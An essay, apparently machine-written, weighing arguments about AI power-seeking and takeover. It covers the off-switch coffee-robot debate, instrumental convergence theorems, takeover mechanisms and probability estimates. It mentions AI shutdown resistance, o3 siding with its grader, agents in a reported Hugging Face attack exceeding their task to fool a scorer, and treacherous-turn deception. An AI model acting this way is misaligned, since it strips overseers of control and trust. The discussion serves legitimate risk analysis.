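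Russell put this to LeCun in a public exchange on Facebook in October 2019, after the article came out. He described a simple decision problem in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a person might switch it off, and the robot can prevent this. Suppose the robot scores 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 otherwise, and there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, it scores 0.99 on average. If it disables the switch, and doing so carries no penalty, it scores 1. A robot that maximises its score will therefore disable the switch, without hatred or any wish for power.

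LeCun replied that the robot's interest in preserving itself would end as soon as it had delivered the coffee. He also thought that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. If the machine misbehaved in an unforeseen way, they could add new terms to its objective, much as laws and education do for people. In the example, designers might deduct 0.05 points for touching the switch. Disabling the switch would then score 0.95, and the robot would leave it alone.

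Russell answered with the example of Facebook, LeCun's employer. LeCun had mentioned that the company no longer chose what to show people by maximising clicks. Russell pointed out that it had stopped because clicks were the wrong objective, and that by then its system had been maximising them among billions of users.

The safeguard in the coffee example is also easy to get wrong. If the chance of a switch-off rises from 1 to 10 per cent, leaving the switch alone scores 0.90, and a penalty of 0.05 no longer deters the robot. Even a large penalty for touching the switch wouldn't stop the robot from locking the kitchen door so that nobody could reach the switch.

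LeCun's reply may still be right, since designers can test a robot, find such mistakes and correct them. But in making it, he gives up the claim that the robot would have no reason to resist. He predicts instead that designers will notice the reason and remove it. OpenAI's o3 is some evidence against being very confident in this engineering forecast, because it learned to side with its grader against what it believed the company's leaders wanted.

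### How often staying on is best

We know the coffee robot's goal, but instrumental convergence is supposed to hold also for agents whose final goals we don't know. A small calculation shows why someone might believe this.

Suppose that switching an agent off leads to one outcome, while staying on lets it choose between two others. We don't know how much the agent values any of the three, so we draw each value independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the agent's favourite. The favourite is the switched-off outcome with probability 1/3, and one of the other two with probability 2/3, so staying on is best two times in three. If staying on gives a choice of *n* outcomes, the probability is

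P(staying on is best) = *n* ÷ (*n* + 1).

With 9 outcomes that is 90 per cent, and with 99 it is 99 per cent. The calculation doesn't assume a survival instinct, and an agent whose favourite outcome is being switched off will let people do it.

The AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in 2021, which the philosopher David Thorstad sets out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* before criticising them. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each, and a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Turner and colleagues take any set of rewards and shuffle it among the states in every possible way, so they don't need to draw the rewards at random. For example, the values 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three outcomes above in six ways. The switched-off outcome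 gets the 3 in two of them, so staying on is best in the other four, which is again two-thirds.

They define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over the rewards it might have:

Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

*V*(*s*) is the total discounted reward from the best course of action starting in state *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because power concerns the future, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and evenly from between 0 and 1, and an agent that stays on can settle permanently in whichever of two further states it prefers. Being switched off then has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw, while staying on has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two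 draws.

The first theorem compares what an agent can reach from two states. If the options from one state include a relabelled copy of the options from the other, the first state has at least as much power under most shuffles. "Most" here means that at least as many shuffles favour the first state as favour the other. The second theorem concerns actions that lead into separate regions. If one region contains a relabelled copy of the other, entering the larger region tends to be the best action. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can never leave, so almost any other option is better under most shuffles. Turner and colleagues conjectured from this that agents would tend to gather resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but they did not prove it.

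### Trained goals are not random draws

An agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. Thorstad considers an agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. It will shut itself down, even though most ways of shuffling its values would make it stay on. The theorems are therefore informative about a real AI only if its developers could easily have ended up with an AI that had one of the shuffled sets of values.

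Developers train a system towards particular behaviour and test the result, so the values in the calculation should not all come from the same distribution. Suppose that training succeeds 95 per cent of the time in making an agent prefer to shut down on request, and otherwise leaves it with random values and a choice of nine outcomes besides shutdown. The agent will then want to stay on in 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5 per cent, of cases. The 90 per cent figure from the worked example still affects the answer, but the success rate of the training matters much more.

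Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a version of instrumental convergence without claiming that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. The worry, as he reconstructs it, is that if most possible goals would give an AI reason to seek power, developers will find it hard to be sure before release that they have trained the tendency out. He takes no firm view on how hard it would be.

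Counting outcomes causes another difficulty. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the second theorem implies that most shuffles favour going there. In the worked example, an agent with two possible outcomes if it stays on and a hundred ways of counting sheep would choose to count sheep with probability 100/102, or about 98 per cent.

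If that conclusion is right, we can make agents safe by offering them Dreamland. It seems more likely that a sensible agent would regard all the ways of counting sheep as much the same. But then the number of states behind a door isn't a good guide to whether an agent will go through it, and the argument about shutdown relied on that number. A defender can reply that agents are likely to care about the differences between the outcomes of staying on, but not about the differences between ways of counting sheep. This is plausible, but it assumes something about what agents care about, and the theorems were supposed to work without such an assumption.

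The defender could also argue that training often goes wrong. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it learned to value the keys as well. When there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts such cases but points out that they mostly involve very simple systems, and that a small error in an AI's goals needn't be dangerous. For example, an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but hardly a threat to humanity.

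Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everybody tumours to test its drugs. Thorstad put this plan to the language model GPT-4o, which rejected it and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer shows that a language model needn't take an instruction as literally as Russell's imaginary system does. It is weaker evidence about what a model would do during a long task, because some agents in the Hugging Face attack recognised that they were exceeding their task and carried on. Thorstad is right, though, that no known failure of training has produced an AI with anything like a settled aim of ruling people.

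### The costs of seeking power

Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence already includes the step that Thorstad disputes, from finding power useful to pursuing it. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, and he hopes for his monthly pay, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An argument for takeover requires an even stronger claim, that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, which the theorems don't establish.

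In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses the example of becoming a billionaire. A billion dollars would help with most people's aims, yet few people try to get it, because it would take too much time and they would probably fail. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to bring somebody milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop and gather resources.

We can add a cost to the worked example. Suppose that the agent's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that avoiding shutdown costs it *c* on the same scale. The cost might be time, the risk of failure or the agent's own dislike of overriding people. Resisting is worthwhile if the best of the *n* outcomes, minus *c*, is still better than the switched-off outcome. The probability of that is

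P(resisting is best) = 1 − *c* − (1 − *c*ⁿ⁺¹) ÷ (*n* + 1).

| Outcomes to choose from | No cost | Cost of 0.2 | Cost of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67 per cent | 47 per cent | 21 per cent |
| 9 | 90 per cent | 70 per cent | 40 per cent |
| 99 | 99 per cent | 79 per cent | 49 per cent |

However many outcomes there are, the probability that the agent resists shutdown never rises above 1 − *c*, where *c* is how much it loses by resisting. Even an agent with endless options won't resist if it would lose enough by doing so. Taking over the world is a much bigger step than resisting shutdown, and the agent would presumably lose more by doing it.

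The philosopher Nate Sharadin has argued that extreme power often does little more for an agent's goal than moderate power would. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, reply that this depends on the goal. More power would always help an agent "maximise pleasure", but "have fun tonight" has a natural limit. LeCun's remark about the coffee robot works because fetching one cup of coffee is a similarly limited goal. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals. They add that an agent able to do many things at once could also seek power even if it had a more direct route to its goal, just as people who need water above all still look after their health in other ways.

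They also argue that a sufficiently superior AI would find it easy to disempower humanity, so the downsides of doing so would be small. Gallow warns against this kind of assumption. A downside is something the agent doesn't want, so calling the downsides small assumes something about its desires. This is a good point about downsides such as hurting people, which an AI may dislike just as much however intelligent it becomes. It is less convincing about time and the risk of failure, because a more capable agent can usually act faster and fail less often whatever it wants.

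People's attitudes to power don't settle the matter. Thorstad says that most normal people find world domination rather unappealing, and that this is partly why so few seek it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it plausible that many would take control of humanity if they could do so securely. Hardly anyone has ever had the opportunity, so history is little help in deciding between these views.

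Another objection is that an AI may not maximise anything. Its training might leave it with a bundle of habits, each triggered by certain situations, instead of one goal that it pursues everywhere. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that very capable systems will probably plan, because planning is such a flexible way to solve problems, and that a system that plans can notice that power would be useful. That makes instrumental goals more likely, but the system may also have habits that stop it from seeking power.

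### What randomly chosen desires would favour

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random, and asks what a rational agent would then tend to do. In a one-off choice between any two acts, each is equally likely to be the better one. With three or more acts, the agent tends to favour those that leave less to chance. This is because a strong desire for or against a nearly certain outcome makes the act very attractive or very unattractive, while the values of many possible outcomes tend to average out. The effect can be modest, as in one example where the agent chooses among three acts with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

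This tendency doesn't clearly favour survival. A highly disruptive agent may leave more to chance by staying alive than by ending its life, since it can't foresee everything it would go on to do. Gallow finds two other tendencies, one towards keeping one's present desires and one towards acts that offer more choices later. The worked example shows the latter, since staying on led to a further choice. Gallow concludes that the three tendencies together give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would probably end in catastrophe.

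Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that most of Gallow's analysis concerns one-off decisions, whereas a dangerous AI would make a long series of decisions, where keeping options open matters more. But an agent that wants to keep its options open might have a reason to leave people alone, because getting rid of them would remove every option that involves dealing with them.

Gallow's finding about keeping one's desires is also open to dispute. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. The usual reasoning is that an agent that gives up a goal is less likely to achieve it. But once the agent has given up the goal, it isn't failing to take the means to anything it wants. Even if this is correct, an AI might preserve its goals for another reason, such as training having made it value keeping them.

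Tarsney gives the most general account of when power is attractive. He treats an agent's power as the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. If one option lets an agent do everything another option does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first option extends what the agent can do in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival usually fits this description because a surviving agent can normally still do nothing, which has roughly the same result as being dead.

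Most real choices involve tradeoffs, though, so there may be no fact about which option offers more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 will rule out the fourth, for an expected value of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 will make that one more likely, for an expected value of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Predicting which option an agent will choose therefore requires knowing something about how its values are distributed. Tarsney proves that no ranking of every possible situation by power avoids this problem.

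These results bear on a broader criticism by Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*. Arepo, who doesn't claim to be an expert, thinks the concept's definition has always been too vague to yield real predictions and probably can't be repaired. "Incoherent" is too strong, because Tarsney defines several versions of the thesis precisely and proves some of them. But Arepo is right that people have used the term loosely. Someone who accepts that power would be useful to many agents can easily come to expect, without further argument, that those agents will seize it.

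Arepo also groups instrumental convergence with other sweeping predictions that people made before there was any evidence, which have a poor record. The comparison is fair, but it applies equally to Zador and LeCun's "It wouldn't", which they wrote about machines that nobody had built.

### When an AI would have a reason to take control

Power doesn't always come at somebody else's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that each of them could get any topping just by suggesting it, so they all have complete power over the pizza at once. An AI that wanted much the same things as people, or was willing to defer to them, could become very powerful without disempowering anybody. But agents that want different things and won't defer have a reason to limit one another's power.

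The strength of that reason depends on how much power an agent could gain. If it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, it would do nearly as well as possible whatever it valued. Tarsney therefore expects most agents that maximise expected value to find power on that scale worth seeking, unless they are already doing very well or would lose a lot by seeking it. Where many strong rivals limit one another's power, even the strongest can't expect to gain nearly this much, and instrumental convergence may predict very little about how an AI would behave.

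Much of Zador and LeCun's argument therefore stands. Intelligence doesn't create a wish to rule, and the theorems don't show that competent training will give an AI one. But an AI without that wish could still have a reason to take control. An AI with an open-ended goal would have one if it cared little about harming people and could take over with little effort or loss and a good chance of success. Its goal and its concern for people depend on how developers train it, while the difficulty of taking over depends on what it could do against human opposition.

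## Failing to see how an AI could take over

An AI with a reason to take control would also need a way to do it, and many sceptics say that nobody has described a believable one. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* lists these "How-skeptics" separately from the "Why-skeptics". Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, complains that extinction scenarios contain tens of thousands of words on the computer science but describe the killing in "two or three vague paragraphs". Kaveh, a physicist, has always assumed that machines could surpass the best people at nearly everything, and doubts only that this would lead to extinction.

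### A cause without a mechanism

In its strongest form, the objection is that a claim that one thing will cause another deserves little credence if nobody knows how it could. A doctor can reasonably doubt that a copper bracelet cures arthritis, because there is no known way for copper on the wrist to heal a joint. The exception is when people have already observed the effect. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and they were right to, because they had seen it work. But no AI has ever taken over, so people who predict a takeover have no such observations to rely on.

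People who argue that an AI could take over often answer those who can't see how by saying that a sufficiently intelligent AI would find a way. But the same answer could defend almost any claim, including that a sufficiently intelligent AI would travel faster than light. Even a superintelligence can't beat a careful opponent at noughts and crosses, because the opponent can always force a draw. Intelligence can help an AI find a way to take over only if one exists, and whether one exists is the point in dispute.

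Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a related complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They argue that a theory that makes predictions about future superintelligence but none about earlier systems is effectively unfalsifiable, and they call the book's method closer to theology than science. They mainly criticize the book's assumptions about an AI's motives, but the complaint also applies to claims about how an AI could take over. If the reply to every obstacle is that a superintelligence would get around it, no fact about the world could count as evidence against takeover.

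Someone who says only that they can't think of a way for an AI to take over is relying on a failure to conceive. Like the detective at the window, they can infer that there is no way only if they would probably have found one if it existed. That is doubtful when the AI is supposed to be far more capable of planning than they are.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky makes this point with chess in *Belief in Intelligence*. He can't predict the next move of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, and he would guess the same move for any lesser grandmaster in the same position. But because he believes Kasparov is the better player, he can still make the testable prediction that the game will end in one of the many positions that are wins for Kasparov. That prediction requires knowing what Kasparov is trying to achieve and how good he is at achieving it.

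It would be unreasonable to demand that someone who predicts Kasparov will beat a beginner at chess also predict his moves. Anyone who could predict his move in every position could play as well as he does. The beginner will probably see no danger until very late, but would see none in a harmless position either, so not seeing any is hardly evidence of being safe. Similarly, if an AI were far better at planning than people, their failure to see how it could win would be very weak evidence that it couldn't.

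This only cancels the sceptic's evidence, and doesn't supply any evidence for takeover. The beginner expects to lose because of Kasparov's results, which chess players summarise in ratings. A player rated *d* points above an opponent can expect to score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half,

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

Under the Elo formula, a player with a 400-point rating lead has an expected score of 0.91, and a player with an 800-point lead has an expected score of 0.99. Players have checked this formula, at least roughly, over a vast number of games. Nobody has a comparable formula for converting an AI's lead in intelligence into its chance of controlling a country.

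### How far the world resembles a chessboard

Kaveh thinks the chess analogy fails because it makes too little allowance for physical friction. A chess move takes effect at once, but moving enough material across the globe to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, however clever the plan. People might also notice the preparations for a worldwide attack. Kaveh suspects that scenario writers are extrapolating from hacking a computer to acting in the physical world. In the attack on Hugging Face, AI agents found a route that the people in charge hadn't foreseen, but the whole attack took place on computers.

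Some contests may also favour the defender, however much more intelligent the attacker is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses the worry that a country with superintelligence could neutralise its rivals' nuclear deterrents. It cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that the rivals could adopt countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

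Chess players also start with equal forces, whereas in a conflict with an AI, people would start with nearly all the factories, weapons and legal authority. A grandmaster who gives up a queen at the start can lose to a good club player. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes intelligence from resources, authority to act and the ability to coordinate with others, and points out that a high test score is no evidence that an AI has the other three. An AI would have to acquire them while it was still the weaker side.

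The number of opponents matters less in chess than one might expect. In 1999 Kasparov won a game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move. But the voters could make only one move at a time, whereas governments, companies and armies can all act at once. An AI that outwitted one of them would still have to deal with the rest.

Luck makes any one contest harder to predict, but it need not favour people. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) argue that small risks accumulate over thousands of years. An independent 0.1 per cent chance of disaster each year would mean about a 63 per cent chance over a thousand years. This calculation assumes people learn nothing from near misses. Barnett and colleagues expect them to learn a good deal, because AI systems would first pass through a stage at which they could resist control in some circumstances but not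 others. They compare such systems to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which can't easily take over the world.

Yudkowsky also gives a less tidy example than chess. A friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict a single turn but confidently expects to arrive, despite traffic, accidents and other drivers. This kind of prediction therefore doesn't depend on fixed rules or full information. The visitor does have to know that the friend wants to get to the airport, drives well enough and knows the city. There also has to be a usable route, because better driving won't help if the only bridge to the airport has collapsed.

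The evidence that an AI could take over is indirect. Small groups have seized control of countries of millions, so rulers don't have to outnumber the people they rule. But those groups were human, usually had many supporters, and never controlled the whole world.

*The Problem* avoids this difficulty by defining superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic and military ones. People would probably lose to such an AI if it turned against them, because winning depends mostly on economic and military capacity. But a sceptic can then ask how any AI would become that capable, which is much the same question as before.

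Physical friction is a weaker objection to a gradual takeover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes people handing over one decision after another because automated systems seem to do the job better. People build and connect these systems themselves, so nothing has to be done in secret. A hospital might keep the right to switch its system off but no longer have staff who could manage without it. However, people haven't lost control as long as they can realistically take the decisions back.

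In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) doubts that armed forces will hand much over to AI soon. Steckler, who commanded an American army company, points out that some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about thirty years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. Delays like this are good evidence against a takeover by 2030 but weaker evidence that one will never happen, because the cavalry did eventually give up its horses.

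### Detailed stories and vague claims

People who predict a takeover face a dilemma when sceptics ask them for a mechanism. If they say only that an AI would gain control somehow, there is nothing to picture. If they tell a detailed story, it is easier to picture but less likely to come true, because every added detail is another thing that has to happen. For any two events,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

Even experts can judge a detailed scenario more likely than a general one that includes it. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability because the invasion made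 the break easier to imagine, even though a break for any reason must be at least as likely as a break together with an invasion.

Suppose a takeover story has five steps. An AI becomes capable enough, has a goal that control would serve, gets past its safeguards, gains the resources it needs and overcomes human opposition. If each step has a 50 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of the whole story is

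0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.03125,

or about 3 per cent. Steckler reasons in this way, granting that no single obstacle is insurmountable but arguing that a takeover is improbable because so many events have to come together.

The probability of the whole takeover story depends on how the odds change from one step to the next. An AI that had got past its safeguards would probably be good at other things too, so its later steps might be easier. If the first step has a 50 per cent chance and each of the four later steps has an 80 per cent chance, the whole story has about a 20 per cent chance.

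Nor is 3 per cent the probability of takeover by any route, because this story could fail while another came true. Suppose there are 20 possible routes, each with a 3.125 per cent chance. If they were completely independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − (1 − 0.03125)²⁰ ≈ 47 per cent.

The 20 routes wouldn't be independent, since every route requires a capable AI with a reason to seek control. Suppose they all share the first three steps and differ only in the last two. The chance that all three shared steps happen is 12.5 per cent, so the total chance of takeover can't exceed 12.5 per cent, however many routes share those steps. If the routes are otherwise independent, the total is just under that limit.

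Refuting one takeover story therefore does little to rule out takeover, and listing many stories adds little support if they all depend on the same doubtful step. Sceptics do better to attack a step that every route to takeover shares. Steckler proposes that every route requires people to be careless enough to give AI the power it needs.

### Breaking the question into conditions

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, from October 2026, examines which barriers would have to fail instead of relying on a single story. A developer might fail to give a system the right goals, tests might miss the problem, and limits on the system's access might be too loose. Regulators might then act too late, attempts to stop the system might fail, and society might be unable to recover. These failures could happen in a different order, and some routes bypass some barriers. People can examine each barrier separately,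 and evidence that one is weak isn't evidence that all of them would fail.

The analysis accepts that critics who call extinction scenarios science fiction have identified a real weakness, because some stories are more detailed than the evidence allows. It doesn't estimate the overall risk, but it does divide it up. Write C for a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation that involves AI, and E for a permanent outcome, meaning extinction, irreversible collapse or a lasting loss of human influence. If Q is the chance of avoiding every such outcome after a catastrophe, then

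P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E and not C).

If the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, and the chance of a permanent outcome after it is also 10 per cent, the first term is 1 per cent. A sceptic who refuted every story about a sudden disaster would address only that term. The last term covers a gradual loss of control without a disaster.

Cappelen and colleagues turn the sceptic's question round and ask how humanity would survive. They describe four survival stories:

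- technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful;
- cultural plateau: humanity bans the research;
- alignment: the goals of extremely powerful systems keep them from destroying humanity;
- oversight: people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of doing so.

Humanity is lost only if all four stories fail. The table gives four imaginary people's estimates of the chance that each story succeeds if those above it have failed.

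| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90 per cent | 50 per cent | 10 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Cultural plateau | 90 per cent | 50 per cent | 20 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Alignment | 90 per cent | 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Oversight | 90 per cent | 50 per cent | 40 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Humanity is lost | 0.01 per cent | 6.25 per cent | 21.6 per cent | 65.6 per cent |

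Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is unreasonably confident. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of at most 80 per cent must be at least 75 per cent sure of alignment or oversight to put the risk below 5 per cent.

This is a fair challenge to anyone who treats survival as the default, but it doesn't explain how an AI could take over. Cappelen and colleagues define "extremely powerful" systems as ones with the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival, and they leave aside how such systems would do it. Kaveh could answer that even a superintelligence would not be extremely powerful in that sense, and give the first row a very high figure. Their totals are also not quite probabilities of takeover, because they include destruction by terrorists using AI and exclude a future in which AI systems rule but leave people free in their personal lives.

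Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, argues that risk estimates based on survival stories are too high if they omit any, while those based on destruction stories are too low if they do. One survival story that could be missed is that many misaligned AI systems might hold one another in check without human oversight. Dung therefore treats survival stories as giving an upper bound and destruction stories a lower bound, and recommends using both. He also suggests that concrete scenarios are easier to assess than general premises, which is a reason to keep writing them even though each is improbable.

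In reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their figure is an upper bound and agree to add rival AI systems as a fifth story. If the moderate optimist gave that story a 50 per cent chance too, the risk would fall from 6.25 to about 3 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that they have missed much else. They say that someone who has thought of illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter has probably covered the reasons a friend might not turn up to a party. But people know those reasons from long experience of parties, and they have no such experience of living alongside superintelligent machines.

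Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that relationships between the layers make the risk higher than it first appears to someone with no reason to favour any estimate. Suppose somebody thinks the strong optimist and the pessimist are equally likely to be right. On average they give each story a 50 per cent chance of failing, so they might expect a total risk of 6.25 per cent, like the moderate optimist. But the total is halfway between 0.01 and 65.6 per cent, or about 33 per cent. It is higher because the first story's failure would suggest that the pessimist was right, raising the chance of the second failing too from 50 to 82 per cent.

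## Whether conceiving a catastrophe deserves the same discount

Nobody has ever seen an AI takeover, so people who predict one rely on imagination as much as sceptics do. Sceptics are often told that failing to imagine a takeover doesn't show that it is impossible, and they can reply that imagining one doesn't show that it is possible, let alone likely.

People can imagine things that are impossible. *Imagining Possibilities* (Gregory 2004) gives the example of children, who easily imagine the sun and the wind competing to get a man's coat off. The contest is impossible, since neither the sun nor the wind can try to do anything. HAL 9000 and Skynet might also be impossible, even though we can imagine them.

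Being able to imagine a harmless machine proves no more than being able to imagine HAL. LeCun can imagine a brilliant assistant that never wants to be in charge, and Andreessen can imagine an endlessly compassionate tutor, but these machines might also turn out to be impossible. Even if a dangerous superintelligence and a harmless one were both possible, people would still want to know which they were going to get.

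### Possibilities that nobody can rule out

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), Danaher accused Bostrom of giving mere possibilities too much weight. Critics of Bostrom had proposed testing a powerful AI in a sealed simulation and releasing it only if it behaved well. Bostrom answered that a hostile AI might behave well until it was too strong for anyone to stop, a scenario he called the treacherous turn.

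Danaher compares Bostrom's answer to one that some religious philosophers give when asked why a good God would let a deer die in agony in a forest fire. They say that God may have reasons beyond human understanding. In both cases, someone appeals to a mind far superior to ours to block an inference from how things seem to how they are. Danaher argues that if we take the treacherous turn seriously, we can't rule out that a system such as Google's self-driving car or Watson, IBM's quiz-show program, is already hiding its intelligence. He thinks this may reveal "an absurdly low modal standard", meaning that people treat far-fetched scenarios as important just because they are possible.

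Danaher also presents the opposite argument, that if Bostrom is right to take such scenarios seriously, people should be much more worried than even Bostrom is and should stop AI research altogether. Danaher doesn't choose between the two arguments or say what the standard should be.

It is reasonable to give a scenario more weight when something besides imagination supports it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so largely to learn how to fool an automatic scorer, so there is now some evidence that models may behave strategically when people test them, though there is still no evidence that Watson was hiding anything. Tests are also more useful than the treacherous turn argument implies, because a model must be good at deception to deceive every tester, and people may catch weaker models first.

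### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Since people use the same imagination to conceive of things and to find them inconceivable, it is natural to assume that both methods are equally reliable. Murphy (2006), in *Reliability Connections Between Conceivability and Inconceivability*, argues that they needn't be. He considers all the propositions on which one person would reach a verdict, either "I can conceive of it, so it is possible" or "it is inconceivable, so it is impossible". He then sorts them by whether they really are possible. This table uses invented numbers:

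| | Really possible | Really impossible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person conceives of it | 50 | 15 | 65 |
| Person finds it inconceivable | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Of the 65 things this person can conceive of, 50 (77 per cent) are possible. Of the 35 they find inconceivable, 20 (57 per cent) are also possible. Their imagination is therefore a fairly good guide to what is possible but a bad guide to what is impossible.

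Murphy begins by calling a method reliable if it gives more true verdicts than false ones. Write *A* and *B* for the possible and impossible propositions that the person conceives of, and *C* and *D* for the possible and impossible ones that they find inconceivable. Suppose that at least as many propositions are possible as impossible:

*A* + *C* ≥ *B* + *D*, so *A* − *B* ≥ *D* − *C*.

If finding things inconceivable is reliable, *D* is greater than *C*. It follows that *A* is greater than *B*, so conceiving is reliable too. The reverse doesn't follow, since in the table *A* is much greater than *B* but *D* is less than *C*.

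Murphy supports the assumption by pairing propositions with their denials. "It will rain in Paris on Friday" and its denial are both possible. "Seven is even" is impossible, but its denial is possible. A proposition and its denial are never both impossible, so possible propositions outnumber impossible ones. Murphy admits that somebody could find a proposition inconceivable while having no view about its denial, but he expects this to be rare.

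Mathematics is an exception. A mathematical truth could not have been false, so exactly one of "91 is prime" and "91 is not prime" is possible. Murphy recommends always testing both and counting one as conceivable only if the other is inconceivable. Someone who follows this rule and wrongly conceives of 91 as prime must also wrongly find it inconceivable that 91 is not prime. Each such mistake counts once against conceivability and once against inconceivability, so the two methods are equally reliable in mathematics.

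Murphy thinks the same holds for logic and many branches of philosophy. Some sceptics believe that "no program wants anything" is a conceptual truth. If it is, it is the same kind of claim as "91 is not prime", and Murphy's result favours neither the sceptics nor their critics. A forecast about what AI systems will do is more like a claim about the weather in Paris.

Steffensen doubts that the counting works at all. There are plausibly infinitely many possible propositions and infinitely many impossible ones, and neither infinity seems larger. Infinite collections are hard to compare by size. For example, there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, because every whole number can be paired with its double. Murphy could reply that he needs to count only the verdicts a person would plausibly reach, which are finite. But then the count depends on which propositions people choose to test.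 Philosophers often pick difficult ones on purpose, so their verdicts may not be typical.

Murphy also says that his result doesn't depend on how strict the standard of reliability is, but this seems to be a mistake. Suppose that 51 propositions are possible and 49 are impossible. Somebody can conceive of 50 of the possible ones and 40 of the impossible ones, and finds the other 10 inconceivable. Nine of those 10 are impossible, so the person's judgements of inconceivability are right 90 per cent of the time. But only 50 of the 90 propositions they can conceive of, or 56 per cent, are possible. Inconceivability can therefore be a reliable guide to impossibility even when conceivability is hardly better than chance as a guide to possibility.

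Even the first table is less favourable to people who imagine catastrophes than it looks. Calling all 100 propositions possible would be right 70 per cent of the time, and conceiving of a proposition raises the probability that it is possible only to 77 per cent. Finding a proposition inconceivable raises the probability that it is impossible from 30 to 43 per cent. With these numbers, judging a proposition impossible because it is inconceivable is wrong more often than right. But finding it inconceivable should still change people's minds more than conceiving of it would, which is enough for the evidential thesis.

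### What an ideal reasoner could not conceive

Cutter (2023), in *The Inconceivability Argument*, trusts inconceivability more than conceivability. Writing about consciousness, he argues that nobody could conceive of a vivid experience of pink consisting wholly in the movements of colourless atoms that feel nothing, and concludes that the experience doesn't consist wholly in those movements.

Cutter contrasts this with a traffic jam. Cars slow down after an accident, the cars behind them slow down too, and soon traffic is hardly moving for miles. People can easily conceive of the jam consisting in nothing more than that. But nobody can conceive of a jam that consists wholly in a bearded man saying "abra kadabra". People can imagine the words *causing* a jam by magic, but they can't see how saying them could *be* one.

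He prefers this kind of argument because the known counterexamples all target the inference from conceivability to possibility. Many philosophers think that particles arranged in the shape of a chair must make up a chair. Yet we can conceive of particles arranged that way that make up nothing. If those philosophers are right, we can conceive of something impossible. Such examples show that conceiving is an unsafe guide to what is possible, but they don't show that anything true is inconceivable.

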